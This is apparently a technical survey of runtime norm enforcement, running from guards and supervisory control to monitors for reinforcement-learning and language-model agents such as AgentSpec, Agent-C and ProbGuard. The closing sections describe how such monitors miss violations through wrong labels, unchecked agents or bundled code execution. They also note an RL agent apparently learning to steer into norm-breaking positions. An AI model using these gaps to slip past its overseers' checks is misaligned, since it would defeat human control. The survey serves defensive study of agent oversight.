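|---|---|---|
| bridge, high wind | yes | It violates the norm |
| bridge, low wind | yes | The wind can rise |
| road, low wind | no | The enforcer can keep the truck off the bridge, and wind on the road is harmless |
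| road, high wind | no | The enforcer can keep the truck off the bridge |

The guard allows every step it cannot block and blocks every other step that leads to a marked state, so the truck never enters the bridge. As with the basic rule, no initial state may be marked, and a norm that depends on the history requires the product.

This guard is optimal because it allows every run that any other successful guard allows. Any guard that enforces the norm has to avoid the violating states, then the states from which an unblockable step leads to them, and so on through every round of marking. The new guard blocks no other states. It isn't perfect, though, because it also excludes trucks that would have crossed in calm weather. Optimal and perfect enforcement therefore differ when some steps are unblockable. The canonical guard is unsafe here because there is always a compliant run in which the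 wind stays low.

The builder can make some crossings possible again by adding information to the model. Suppose a weather station can guarantee low wind for the next two steps, and a truck always needs one step to enter the bridge and one to leave it. The guard can then open the barrier after such a forecast. But if a truck can break down on the bridge, the barrier has to stay closed, since the enforcer can't block a truck from standing still.

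Deadlines are also hard to enforce when an agent can simply do nothing. In the earlier model of a customer's query, the guard enforced a deadline by closing the waiting state at the last moment, which left answering as the only step. This works if software sends the answer as soon as waiting is no longer an option. If a person has to write the answer, closing the waiting state doesn't produce one, and time still passes, so waiting is an unblockable step. The marks then spread from the missed deadline back to the arrival of the query, and from there to the initial state, which leads only to that arrival. No guard can enforce the deadline in that model. If the office could also decline queries, a guard could enforce the deadline, but only by making the office decline every query.

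### Supervisory control theory

Supervisory control theory, which Ramadge and Wonham founded in the 1980s, covers such cases in general. They divide events into controllable ones, which a supervisor can disable, and uncontrollable ones, which it cannot.

Let *L* be the set of finite event sequences that the system can produce, *K* the set of desired ones, and Σᵤ the set of uncontrollable events. *K̄* stands for all beginnings of sequences in *K*. A supervisor can restrict the system to exactly the sequences in *K̄* only if

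*K̄*Σᵤ ∩ *L* ⊆ *K̄*.

In words, if the events so far are the beginning of a desired sequence and an uncontrollable event can happen next, the events including that one must also be the beginning of a desired sequence. The truck example does not meet this condition because "enter" is the beginning of the desired sequence "enter, leave", and the wind can rise after "enter", but no desired sequence begins with "enter, rise".

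When the test fails, the supervisor must aim for a smaller set of sequences that passes it. If two sets pass, their union also passes, so there is always a largest passing set. In the truck example, this largest set contains the sequences in which the truck never enters the bridge. The marking rule computes the same set state by state.

Dastani, Sardina and Yazdanpanah (2017) apply this theory to norms in *Norm Enforcement as Supervisory Control*. They use it to model three well-known types of enforcement mechanism, and can synthesise mechanisms automatically for a special but fairly expressive class of systems and properties. Within this class, a builder can use existing control engineering techniques instead of writing the enforcement mechanism by hand.

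### Which norms survive unblockable actions

Schneider's monitors, which can only halt a program, enforce safety properties at most. But halting a program doesn't stop a clock. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, a paper from 2012, therefore distinguish controllable actions from actions that a monitor can only observe. They compare two policies, both of them safety properties:

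- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three time units.
- The system must deliver within three time units of every request.

A monitor can enforce the login policy by observing the failure, counting clock ticks and refusing logins until enough time has passed. It doesn't need to control failures or ticks, because only a login can break the policy. The monitor cannot enforce the delivery policy, because a clock tick breaks it and the monitor cannot block ticks. Before that tick, a delivery could still arrive in time, so there is no reason to intervene, and afterwards it is too late.

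Basin and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a policy exactly when three conditions hold:

1. Every violation becomes final with a controllable action.
2. A program can decide whether a given finite sequence is the beginning of some compliant one.
3. The empty sequence complies.

Enforcement here means that the monitor prevents every violation and never stops a compliant execution, which is perfect enforcement in the terms used for guards. For guards, the first condition adds a requirement to the two-part test for perfect enforcement, namely that an unblockable step must never turn a history into a bad prefix. If one did, a perfect guard would have to allow the history before that step, because some compliant run continues it, and then could not stop the step. If this requirement and the two original conditions hold, the canonical guard is perfect and never has to block an unblockable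 step.

The norm for the bridge fails this test because the wind causes the violation. The builder can still enforce the stricter norm "never enter the bridge when the wind could rise", since only the truck can break it. The builder can use the test by Basin and his co-authors to check whether the original norm is enforceable as it stands and, if it isn't, use the marking rule to find the least restrictive substitute for the given model.

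The difficulty of the test depends on how the builder writes the policy.

| Form of the policy | Complexity of the test |
|---|---|
| Finite automaton, or LTL without time limits | PSPACE-complete |
| LTL with explicit time limits | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Pushdown automaton, which has an unlimited stack | Undecidable |

A stack is useful for a rule such as "after a failure, undo all actions in reverse order before continuing". Basin and his co-authors show that a monitor can enforce this rule if it can control failures but not if it can only observe them, because another failure may occur while the system is undoing its actions.

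They also describe how to build the monitor for an enforceable LTL policy. The monitor keeps the set of automaton states that fit the actions so far and drops any state from which no compliant sequence continues. If a controllable action would leave the set empty, the monitor halts the system. They mention a gentler arrangement, closer to how a guard works, in which the system requests permission before each controllable action and tries a different one after a refusal.

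### Actions that agents take at the same time

Two delivery robots stand at opposite ends of a narrow corridor. In each step, each robot can go or wait, and the only forbidden joint action is for both to go. A guard in the 2015 model blocks the state in which both are in the corridor and allows the other three outcomes. But the robots might choose at the same moment, and the enforcer might only be able to disable individual robots' actions in advance.

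| The enforcer disables | Outcomes that remain | Can the robots break the norm? |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | all four | yes |
| *go* for robot 1 | both wait, or only robot 2 goes | no |
| *go* for robot 2 | both wait, or only robot 1 goes | no |
| *go* for both | both wait | no |

Disabling *go* for both robots is stricter than necessary. The middle two options are each as permissive as the norm allows. A guard that allowed everything either of them allows would have to enable *go* for both robots, which could then collide, so this step has no most general guard. In supervisory control, the union of two acceptable solutions is acceptable, but this fails when the enforcer has to disable each agent's actions separately.

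A guard that uses the history can restrict the robots fairly. With one bit of memory, it can enable *go* for robot 1 in odd steps and for robot 2 in even steps, so neither robot waits more than one step for its turn. LTL with past cannot express whether the number of steps so far is even, so the builder has to add the bit to the model as a fact, such as *turn*.

Another rule passes the turn on only after a robot has used it. Robot 2 may go if "not go2 since go1" is true at the end of the history, which means that robot 1 has gone more recently than robot 2. This rule needs no counting, but if robot 1 has the turn and never goes, robot 2 waits forever.

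If the robots have to request permission before they move, the enforcer can avoid the problem. It handles the requests one at a time, granting the first and refusing the second if it arrives in the same step. All three compliant outcomes are then possible, and enforcement is perfect again. This is another reason for the strict ordering that Ferrando requires of a checkpoint. However, the robots have to wait for an answer before every move.

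Without such requests, the search for doomed states has to consider which actions the enforcer can disable. The builder marks a state if, however the enforcer disables individual actions while leaving each agent at least one, some remaining joint action leads to a marked state. Suppose the norm required exactly one robot to go in each step. An enforcer that could disable both *go* and *wait* would leave one robot only *go* and the other only *wait*. If it cannot disable *wait*, both robots can wait, and no guard can enforce the norm.

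### Histories that look the same

If an enforcer cannot distinguish histories *h* and *h′*, it has to give the same answer after both, so any state *s* that the system could enter after *h* and also after *h′* must be in both *G*(*h*) and *G*(*h′*) or in neither.

Suppose the software in the invoice office records approvals and payments but not edits, so the enforcer cannot tell *wait* from *edit*. A payment complies with the norm after "wait, approve, wait" but violates it after "wait, approve, edit". The enforcer sees the same record in both cases, so it has to refuse the payment in both.

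To find such cases, the enforcer keeps a list of every situation that fits the record. In the table, "other" means *wait* or *edit*, and the number is 1 if an approval is in effect.

| Record | Possible situations | Is *pay* open? |
|---|---|---|
| other | (wait, 0) | no |
| other, approve | (approve, 1) | yes |
| other, approve, other | (wait, 1) or (edit, 0) | no |
| other, approve, pay | (pay, 1) | yes |
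| other, approve, pay, other | (wait, 1) or (edit, 0) | no |

The resulting guard allows *pay* only after *approve* or *pay*. This is the best possible guard for an enforcer that cannot see edits and does not block them, although it was unnecessarily strict for the invoice at the start of the report.

Alternatively, an enforcer can sometimes block a step that it cannot observe. It could lock the invoice file after the first approval. This closes *edit* for the rest of the run, so any later "other" must mean *wait*, and the guard can keep *pay* open. This guard allows "approve, wait, pay", but nobody can correct an approved invoice.

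No guard can allow everything that these two allow. Such a guard would have to permit both an edit and a wait after an approval, and then allow *pay* after the wait. Since the two histories look the same to the guard, it would also allow *pay* after the edit. As with the robots, the builder has to choose, here between allowing the edit and allowing *pay* after the wait.

Tracking the possible situations can also take a lot of computation. If the product has *n* pairs of state and memory, the enforcer may have to distinguish up to 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of pairs. It can compute these sets one at a time as the run proceeds, but a builder who wants to search for traps in advance has to consider every reachable set.

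A monitor can sometimes use other evidence to infer actions that its sensors missed. For example, if the amount on an invoice differs from the approved amount, somebody must have edited it. Criado and Such (2015), in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, reconstruct unobserved actions and report that this significantly increases the number of violations a monitor detects. A guard needs such evidence before the payment in order to block it, whereas a monitor can also use evidence that arrives later.

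### Replacing the norm with one that sensors can check

Another way to deal with poor sensors is to change the norm. *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) describes a monitor by the set of yes-or-no tests it can run on a state. Two states are indistinguishable if every test gives the same result for both, and two histories are indistinguishable if their states are indistinguishable at every position. The monitor reports a violation if every history indistinguishable from the observed one violates the norm, and reports compliance if none does. Otherwise its verdict is undefined.

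In one example, a car on a ring road may drive at no more than 60 mph between positions 1 and 3. At position 2, its speed can be 60, 70 or 80 mph. A camera can identify the car's position but can only tell whether its speed is above 70. Cars at 60 and 70 look the same to the camera, so the monitor cannot give a verdict for either.

The remedy is to replace each part of the norm with a condition that the monitor can check. For any fact there are two natural replacements:

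- The *inner approximation* is true only where the answers guarantee the fact.
- The *outer approximation* is true wherever the answers leave the fact possible.

Each norm has a condition that activates it, a fact it requires or forbids, and a deadline. For an obligation, Alechina and colleagues build a new norm from the inner approximations of the condition and the deadline, and the outer approximation of the required fact. For a prohibition, they use the inner approximations of the condition and the forbidden fact, and the outer approximation of the deadline. They prove that every violation of the new norm is a violation of the original. They also prove that no other norm of this form that the monitor can check catches more violations without flagging compliant agents.

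For the car, the required fact is "at position 2 with a speed of 60". Its outer approximation is "at position 2 with a speed of 60 or 70", so the new norm in effect sets the limit at 70. (The paper prints the formula for a speed above 70 instead, which contradicts its own definition.)

This approximation suits penalties because it never punishes a compliant driver. A guard has to err in the opposite direction, since it must close every state that might be a violation. Suppose a barrier uses the camera's reading to decide whether to let a car through to position 2.

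| Speed | Original norm | Approximate norm for penalties | Barrier that prevents every violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | complies | no penalty | closed |
| 70 | violates | no penalty | closed |
| 80 | violates | penalty | closed |

The barrier stays closed at every speed, so the car is stuck at position 1 and the guard deadlocks. The camera is good enough for punishing the worst offenders but not for preventing violations. A camera that could distinguish 60 from the higher speeds would work for both.

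The new norm has to be correct in every system that fits the known facts about the sensors and the norm, not just in one model. This requirement is deliberate. In a particular model, some observable fact may happen to precede every violation, but that connection may disappear if the agents gain one more possible step. A guard that relies on its model is more precise because it uses such connections, but it has to be rebuilt when the model changes.

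Computing the best approximation can take exponential time. With *k* questions there are up to 2ᵏ combinations of answers, and under a standard assumption in cryptography, the best formula can also be exponentially long. Builders also have to publish the new norm so that agents can decide rationally whether to comply. For example, a driver who knows only that the limit is 60 doesn't know which speeds lead to a penalty.

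### Choosing sensors on a budget

Builders can often buy better sensors instead, but they can rarely afford all of them. Criado gives the example of a smart home with three norms. Nobody may raise the thermostat, nobody may lower it, and nobody may open a window while the air conditioner is on. A climate sensor costs 5 and observes everything about the air conditioner and the thermostat. A window sensor costs 1. The budget is 5, so the builder cannot buy both.

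Suppose somebody turns on the air conditioner, raises the thermostat and opens a window. The last two actions are violations. With the window sensor, the monitor detects neither violation, because it can detect that the window is open but not that the air conditioner is on. With the climate sensor, it detects the thermostat violation.

The monitor records each fact as true, false or unknown. A known fact keeps its value until an unobserved action could have changed it. The monitor reports a violation only when its information establishes that the norm was active, and Criado proves that it never reports one that did not occur. The proof assumes that the monitor starts with a complete description of the initial state and that its observations, although incomplete, are accurate.

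To choose sensors, the monitor scores a set by adding up the fractions of each norm's parts that the set covers. The climate sensor scores 8/3, the window sensor 1/3 and both together 3. Finding the best set within the budget is NP-hard, so the monitor uses a greedy algorithm. It builds one set by repeatedly adding the sensor that increases the score most and another by repeatedly adding the sensor with the best score for its cost, then keeps the better set. (The printed pseudocode picks the lowest value each time, contrary to the text.) The chosen set always scores at least ½(1 − 1/e), or about 32%, of the best possible score, and usually comes much closer.

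The score can be misleading for a guard because it gives credit for partial coverage. In the example, the window sensor gets a third of a point for the window norm, although it detects no violation on its own. Partial coverage is a reasonable estimate when a builder buys many sensors whose observations may later complement one another.

In simulations with 100 agents and between 10 and 50 sensors, the share of norms that the chosen sensors could monitor rose with the budget. A norm is perfectly detectable if the sensors observe all its parts directly, and partially detectable if the monitor has to infer some of them from observed actions.

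| Budget as a share of the cost of all sensors | Perfectly detectable norms | Partially detectable norms |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 14% |
| 40% | 52% | 19% |
| 60% | 67% | 18% |
| 80% | 79% | 15% |
| 100% | 89% | 11% |

The monitor detected between 7% and 16% more violations and fulfilments than one that bought the cheapest sensors first. It did 1% to 4% worse than a monitor that predicted the agents' actions and reselected its sensors at every step, but needed 71% to 94% less time. In small simulations, where Criado could try every combination, it achieved 89% of the best possible result.

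The agents in these simulations acted at random. In four standard planning problems, where an agent pursued goals, the monitor did 17% to 114% better than the one that kept changing its sensors and 7% to 12% better than the one that bought the cheapest sensors. The norms and the assignment of sensors were still random, so the figures can be used to compare selection methods but not to predict how many violations a monitor would miss in a particular office or home.

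The figures also count detections, which don't show whether a guard would work. A monitor that detects half the violations is still partly effective, but a guard has to account for every situation that its sensors leave open. In the smart home, a window lock without a climate sensor would have to keep the window shut whenever the air conditioner might be on. A builder with a small budget should therefore fully cover the few norms that require prevention before spending the rest on norms that rely on penalties. Criado would not lock the window at all, because this could frustrate users.

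### Dividing the work among several enforcers

Even if sensors cover everything, their data may not all reach one place. Testerink's doctoral thesis, *Decentralized Runtime Norm Enforcement* (2017), gives several reasons to use more than one enforcer. A central enforcer is a single point of failure and may become too slow as the system grows, and privacy rules can forbid anyone from collecting all the data. The thesis's main example is a network of smart roads that direct autonomous vehicles across regions with different policies.

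In the invoice office, one enforcer could control edits and another payments. To check whether an approval still stands, the payment enforcer has to receive a message about each approval and each edit. A late message about an approval only delays the payment, but if a message about an edit is late, the office may pay for a version that nobody has approved. The edit enforcer should therefore hold back each edit until the payment enforcer confirms that it has closed *pay*. In general, a message that opens a step can arrive late without causing a violation, but a message that closes one has to arrive before the event that makes the step dangerous.

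Enforcers can uphold some norms without exchanging messages during the run. For example, if each robot at the corridor has its own enforcer and both enforcers count the same steps, the enforcers can make the robots take turns.

Testerink's monitors combine local observations into intermediate results and pass these on, as sensors in wireless networks do. This reduces the raw data sent through the system. The thesis measures security by how many monitors an attacker has to capture to learn a sensitive fact. A monitor's tolerance is two, for instance, if an attacker can learn the fact by capturing it and one other monitor, but not by capturing either one alone.

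Several controllers can also interfere with one another. Testerink gives the example of a file system in which an agent can read, write, save and back up. Suppose one controller enforces a save between any two writes, inserting it if necessary, and another enforces a backup immediately after every save. If both controllers react only to the agent's own actions and the agent attempts two writes in a row, the first controller inserts a save, but the second does not add a backup because the agent did not perform the save. The resulting sequence, "write, save, write", violates the backup norm. The correct sequence is "write, save, backup, write".

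To resolve such conflicts, Testerink combines the individual controllers into *collaborative automata*, which enforce all the norms without making conflicting changes. Testerink claims that these automata can enforce every norm that run-time control can enforce in principle. Guards that only block steps cannot undo one another's work, but together they may block every step, as the two invoice rules did after an edit.

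In *Decentralized LTL Enforcement* (Gallay and Falcone, 2021), enforcers correct the system directly. Each component has its own enforcer, which can read and change only that component's facts. At each step, the system waits while the enforcers examine the proposed combination of facts. As in formula progression, they separate what the LTL formula requires now from what it requires later, but they keep a list of alternative ways to satisfy it. An enforcer fills in its component's current facts, removes the alternatives that have become impossible, and sends the rest to an enforcer that can check the remaining facts.

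The method has two versions. In the global version, the enforcers explore every possible combination of facts and choose the permitted one that differs least from the original. In the local version, each enforcer settles its own facts before it passes the result on.

At a crossroads with four traffic lights, a norm requires exactly one pair of opposite lights to be green, either 1 and 3 or 2 and 4. If the system proposes green for lights 1, 2 and 4, the best correction is to switch off light 1. In the local version, the enforcer of light 1 decides first and keeps its light green, because that requires no change and a solution still exists. The other three enforcers then have to switch off lights 2 and 4 and turn light 3 green.

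| | Global version | Local version |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per step for four lights, at most | 6 | 6 |
| Content of a message during the check | Up to 2ᵏ combinations for *k* facts | One partial combination |
| Correction in the example | One light changes | Three lights change |
| Guarantees | No irreparable violation, no unnecessary correction, fewest changes | No irreparable violation, no unnecessary correction |

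Three of the six messages pass the check from light to light, and the other three announce the result. The local version therefore reduces message size and computation, but not the number of messages.

These guarantees depend on strong assumptions: every message arrives unchanged and in order, no enforcer sends false information, and the system waits until the enforcers finish. Gallay and Falcone had not yet implemented the method when they published it, so they give bounds on its overhead but no measurements. The method prevents only irreparable violations. For "eventually *p*", the enforcers can let the system postpone *p* forever, as the canonical guard can.

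Unlike a guard, these enforcers need no model of the system to avoid traps. As long as some sequence of facts still satisfies the formula, they can produce the next step in that sequence themselves. This works for traffic lights, because a program can switch every light, but it would not work for the truck, because no enforcer can set the wind to low.

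## Guarding agents for which no complete model exists

The 2015 method starts from a finite transition system that contains everything the agents could do. Nobody can write such a system for an agent that learned its behaviour by trial and error, or for an agent built on a language model that can write and run any program. A builder can still restrict these agents while they run, but has to give up part of the definition of a guard, usually either the guarantee that the agents can always continue or the guarantee that no violation gets through.

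### Deciding from the history alone

The invoice rule "pay implies (not edit since approve)" does not refer to the transition system. To apply it, an enforcer needs a record of approvals and edits, and the name of the action an agent requests. The enforcer cannot list the available next states, because nobody knows them all, but it can accept or refuse each request. It can prevent every violation if each one is a requested action that it can refuse.

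Such a guard cannot detect a dead end in advance. In the model with two branches, it lets the system get stuck in *s*2, as a guard with a window of 1 does, because the history contains no information that *s*2 leads only to *s*3.

Sometimes a single fact about the system rules out deadlock. If the agents can always take an action that never breaks the norm, such as waiting, the guard is deadlock-free. This holds in the invoice office, so the invoice guard would still be perfect if the payment agent were a language model with a hundred other tools, as long as the record included every approval and every edit.

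An agent can break a norm that has a deadline by waiting. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The robot can break this norm by staying away, without making any request that an enforcer could refuse. A guard that reads only the history can enforce a stricter norm, under which the robot never leaves the kitchen while the stove is on and never switches the stove on from another room. To allow short absences, the builder needs a small part of a model, namely how long the robot takes to get back.

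### Planning on a map during the run

Builders who have no model of the agents may still have a map of the place where they move. Raju, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2019), in *Online Synthesis for Runtime Enforcement of Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, use such a map to prevent collisions. Each agent carries its own enforcer, which can change only that agent's path, except in an emergency. Agents that are close together tell one another their next ℓ intended steps. If two of these paths conflict, the enforcers compute new ones on the spot:

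1. The agent with the lowest priority in the conflict searches for another route. Its search graph has a node for each pair of a place and a time, and no route leads through a node that an agent with higher priority will occupy.
2. If the search finds a route to the agent's goal with at most *k* extra steps, the agent takes it.
3. Otherwise, the agent makes any single safe move. If there is none, it heads for the nearest free place, and the agents in its way each move one step along the same path. The agent with the highest priority never has to move aside.
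4. An agent that reaches its goal drops in priority behind the agents it has met that are still on their way. Every agent therefore has the highest priority at some point and can then follow its path undisturbed.

In one example, a blue and a green agent would enter the same grid cell after two steps. Blue has the lower priority, so its enforcer finds a detour, and blue arrives after five steps instead of three. Green arrives first and then has the lower priority.

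The usual alternative is to compute one central enforcer in advance, which means considering every combination of positions and moves. Raju and colleagues report that this is intractable beyond four agents on a 5 × 5 grid. For 20 agents on a 50 × 50 grid, with ℓ = 10 and *k* = 5, they estimate about 10¹⁸⁸ states. They count only 300 nodes in the search graph for one agent. Under their definition, which has a node for every combination of cell and time, the graph could have up to 40,000 nodes, which is still small enough to search during a run.

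The time per collision depends on how many agents have to change their paths.

| Agents on the 50 × 50 grid | Total time, best case | Total time, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.29 s | 25.8 s |
| 50 | 1.67 s | 83.5 s |
| 60 | 1.70 s | 102 s |

Each worst case is the best case multiplied by the number of agents, because in the worst case the enforcers work one after another. A delay of 83.5 seconds may be acceptable for warehouse robots that can stand still, but not for aeroplanes. The method assumes that agents can wait at every place on the map, and waiting is again the harmless action that rules out dead ends. It also assumes that no single connection is the only link between two parts of the map, and that agents report their intended paths correctly.

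Raju and colleagues prove that the new paths are safe and that every agent reaches its goal. In the introduction, they describe the longest possible detour as linear in the number of agents, n, but their proof gives a quadratic bound of n²ℓ. For 50 agents and ℓ = 10, this is 25,000 steps.

The safety norm in the experiments also does not cover every collision. It forbids two agents from being in the same cell at the same time. Two robots that meet head-on and swap cells in one step never share a cell, so the enforcers would let them collide. The builder has to forbid swaps separately.

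### Filtering the moves of a learning agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent uses rewards to learn to estimate the value of each action in each situation, and its policy picks the action with the highest estimate. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) adds a *normative supervisor* to such an agent. Before each move, the supervisor receives the current state and the possible actions, and removes the actions that would break a norm. The policy then chooses from the rest. Developers can change the norms without retraining the agent.

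The supervisor resembles a guard with a window of one step, except when every action breaks a norm. A deadlock-free guard must keep the agent from ever reaching this position, but the supervisor has no model with which to do so. It therefore returns the "lesser evil". For each action, it counts the norms the action would fulfil, subtracts those it would violate, and keeps the actions with the highest score. The agent can always continue, but it sometimes breaks a norm. Since the score only counts norms, a serious violation counts the same as a minor one.

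The researchers tested the agent in the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player's figure eats pellets in a maze while two ghosts move at random. After the figure eats a power pellet, the ghosts become "scared" and it can eat them for 200 points each. The main norm forbids eating the ghosts. The researchers trained the agent on 250 games and tested it on 1,000 for each set of norms.

| Norms | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
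|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.04 |
| Eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.79, all orange |
| Eat no ghosts and no power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Eat no ghosts and avoid the areas around power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0 |

The ban on eating ghosts hardly affected how often the agent won, but its score fell because it lost the points for ghosts. It still ate 43 ghosts in 1,000 games. Neufeld and colleagues prove that only two kinds of position leave no compliant move: a passage with a scared ghost on each side, and a dead end with a ghost at its mouth. Both are traps like the one in the model with two branches. The supervisor detects the problem only after the agent has made the move it should have avoided. The researchers would like to add a mechanism that plans ahead.

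The ban on power pellets prevents these traps, since ghosts only become scared after the agent eats one. The agent can still win without power pellets, but it won only 13.9% of its games. One reason is that the ban creates new places where ghosts can corner it. The other is that the policy was trained without the ban, so it still ranks the move towards the pellet highest. When the supervisor removes that move, the next best may be to stand still until the situation changes or a ghost eats the agent. Training the agent with the supervisor might help, because the policy would learn routes that remain open. In the case shown in the last row of the table, no training could help, because the forbidden areas also contain ordinary pellets that the agent needs to win.

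In another test, the ban lapsed for the rest of the game once the agent had eaten a ghost. The agent broke the norm 55 times in 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues suggest that the extra rewards taught it to get into positions where it had to eat a ghost. This is plausible, but the difference between these 55 violations and the 43 ghosts eaten under the permanent ban is small enough to be due to chance.

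The supervisor can also apply fallback duties, which a blocking guard never uses. With the added norm "if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must do so standing still", the supervisor allowed a trapped agent only to stop. Its decisions took 1.1 milliseconds on average, but the rare ones in which it had to choose a lesser evil took 46 milliseconds.

### Run-time rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent plans an action, calls a tool, reads the result and plans again. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for rules that interrupt this loop. Each rule specifies a trigger event, conditions to check and a response. A rule for invoices could have the trigger "pay", the condition "no approval is in force" and the response "stop".

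The language has no operators such as "since". A condition is a small program, and for an action it reads the current state and the proposed action. The builder would therefore have to write the code that remembers whether an approval stands. The rules make no predictions either. There are four responses:

- stop the task
- ask the user for permission
- carry out a predefined action
- tell the language model which rule it is about to break, so that it plans a different action

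Only the last, like a guard, lets the agent choose its next step. The formal definition lets the agent carry out the new action without a second check, so a builder should add one.

Wang and colleagues tested the rules on simulated household robots, with ten kinds of hazard. Without rules, the share of dangerous instructions that the agent carried out varied by hazard and was highest, at 78.57%, for breaking and dropping objects. With rules, the agent carried out none, and the share of harmless tasks it completed fell only from 58.62% to 54.26%. But the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, so the result does not show how the rules would handle risks that nobody described.

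In the second test, a programming agent was asked to run risky code. According to the paper's detailed results, the rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs it tried to run, or 79%, although the paper reports elsewhere that they caught more than 90%. The figure rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent's code turned out not to contain the fault it was asked to produce. Most of the remaining misses were in the category of code that leaks information through side channels, where the rules flagged 3 of 25 programs. Human reviewers then judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless and let them run.

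Checking the conditions took under 3 milliseconds, compared with 10 to 25 seconds for a whole task. If the response is to ask the user, the delay depends on how quickly the user answers.

Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, is closer to a guard. Its rules describe the order of events in the agent's trace. It translates them into logical formulas, and at each step a solver checks whether the formulas can be satisfied while the language model is generating its next call. If a call would break a rule, the system goes back and has the model generate a different call, so the agent still chooses among the permitted ones.

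Agents based on leading commercial models followed the rules in 80.56% of cases without Agent-C and in 100% with it. In a comparison on another group of agents, the rules were followed in 82.27% of cases with AgentSpec, 73.8% with DynaGuard (another protective system) and 100% with Agent-C. Agent-C's developers ran this comparison on rules about the order of events, which AgentSpec has no operators for. The 100% rate also follows from Agent-C's design and does not show whether the rules are the right ones. The solver can detect that two rules contradict each other, but it can detect a dead end in the environment only if the formulas describe the environment.

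### Predicting violations from recorded runs

A builder who cannot write a model may be able to estimate one from earlier runs. ProbGuard, the system by Wang and Wei, reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It then counts how often the agent moved from one combination to another. The estimated probability of a step from *s* to *s′* is

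(number of observed steps from *s* to *s′* + 1) / (number of observed steps from *s* + number of possible next states of *s*).

The added 1 prevents the system from treating a step as impossible just because nobody has observed it. An expert still has to specify which steps are possible. The system uses these probabilities to calculate how likely the agent is to stay safe from its current state, and intervenes if that likelihood is below a threshold.

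Suppose the system with two branches has run 50 times and went to *s*1 in 10 runs and to *s*4 in 40. The estimated probability of a step to *s*4 is 41/52, or 79%, which is also the estimated probability of staying safe when starting in *s*0. With a threshold of 70%, ProbGuard does nothing in *s*0, and if the agent then moves to *s*1, the probability drops to zero and ProbGuard raises the alarm too late. With a threshold of 90%, it intervenes in *s*0 every time, although the agent usually takes the safe branch. A guard could use the same estimates and avoid both errors by evaluating each candidate separately. It would close *s*1, where the probability of staying safe is 0, and open *s*4, where it is 1.

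Small risks also add up over long runs. With a 1% risk at every step, the probability of staying safe is 37% after 100 steps and below 1% after 500. For an agent that never finishes, the builder therefore has to limit the prediction to a fixed number of steps, which Wang and Wei mention as an option.

Two kinds of intervention were tested on a simulated household robot controlled by a language model. One ended the task, while the other only added a warning to the model's instructions and left the decision to the agent.

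| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop if the probability of staying safe is below 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop below 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

At the strictest setting, stopping prevented almost all unsafe runs but also five-sixths of completions. Warnings preserved most completions, but one run in seven was still unsafe. Neither method enforces norms as a guard does, because some violations get through at every threshold.

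In simulations of self-driving cars, ProbGuard also had to handle deadlines, such as the rule that a car must move off within ten seconds of a green light. It combines the estimated model with a countdown, much as the product construction combines a transition system with a memory. With a threshold of 30%, the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation, and there were no false alarms on safe drives. The shortest warning came too late to be useful, since the calculation alone takes about 0.1 seconds. The longest warning in the study, 38.66 seconds, required a threshold of 70%, at which every safe drive also set off an alarm.

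For the household robot, each decision took less than 50 milliseconds once the system had stored the probabilities. Wang and Wei estimated these probabilities from only 30 recorded runs per task. They would have needed between 530 and about 100,000 runs to be 95% confident that the error is at most 10 percentage points. This guarantee also assumes that the chosen facts contain everything that matters about the past. In addition, the runs were recorded without interventions, and an agent may behave differently after a warning.

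### Which parts of the guard remain

| Method | Basis for the decision | Looks ahead | Next step after a refusal | Remaining violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-only guard | Record of past events | No | The agent tries another action, if there is one | Those that no refusable action causes |
| Online synthesis | Map, positions and shared plans | A few steps | The enforcer supplies a new path | None, if the map and the plans are correct |
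| Normative supervisor | Current state and stored facts | One move | The agent chooses among the other moves | Those in traps |
| AgentSpec | Current state and proposed action | No | Depends on the response in the rule | Those that the conditions miss or a user permits |
| Agent-C | Trace of events | Only through the logic of the rules | The language model generates another call | None of the written rules |
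| ProbGuard | Current combination of facts | Yes, by probability | The task ends, or the agent decides after a warning | Those it rates as unlikely, or that follow an ignored warning |

### How failures show

An enforcer without a model relies on labels, such as "sensitive file" or "safe to heat", and a wrong label lets a violation pass as a permitted action. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 language model write AgentSpec rules and found several such errors. One rule covered only the sensitive files named in its examples. Another did not classify a kettle of wine as unsafe to put on a stove. The rules stopped 87.26% of the risky programs in the test. For the household robot, the paper gives 95.56% both as the share of dangerous cases stopped and as the share of alarms that were justified, so it is unclear which the figure measures.

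A label can also become wrong between the supervisor's check and the action's effect. In an early Pac-Man test, the agent and a blue ghost moved onto a power pellet at the same moment. The ghost was not scared when the supervisor approved the move, but it had become scared by the time they collided, and the agent ate it. The researchers found the cause in the supervisor's log and added a norm against approaching a power pellet when a ghost is near.

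Other violations never reach the enforcer. AgentSpec checks an agent before each action, after each result and at the end of the task. If a second agent runs without these checks, or a person changes an invoice directly in the database, AgentSpec applies no rule, and the action is missing from the history that later decisions depend on. With several agents, the checkpoint that Ferrando describes therefore has to handle all their calls and keep one shared record. Agents that write programs cause a related problem, because the enforcer receives a single request to run the code, however many files it will change.

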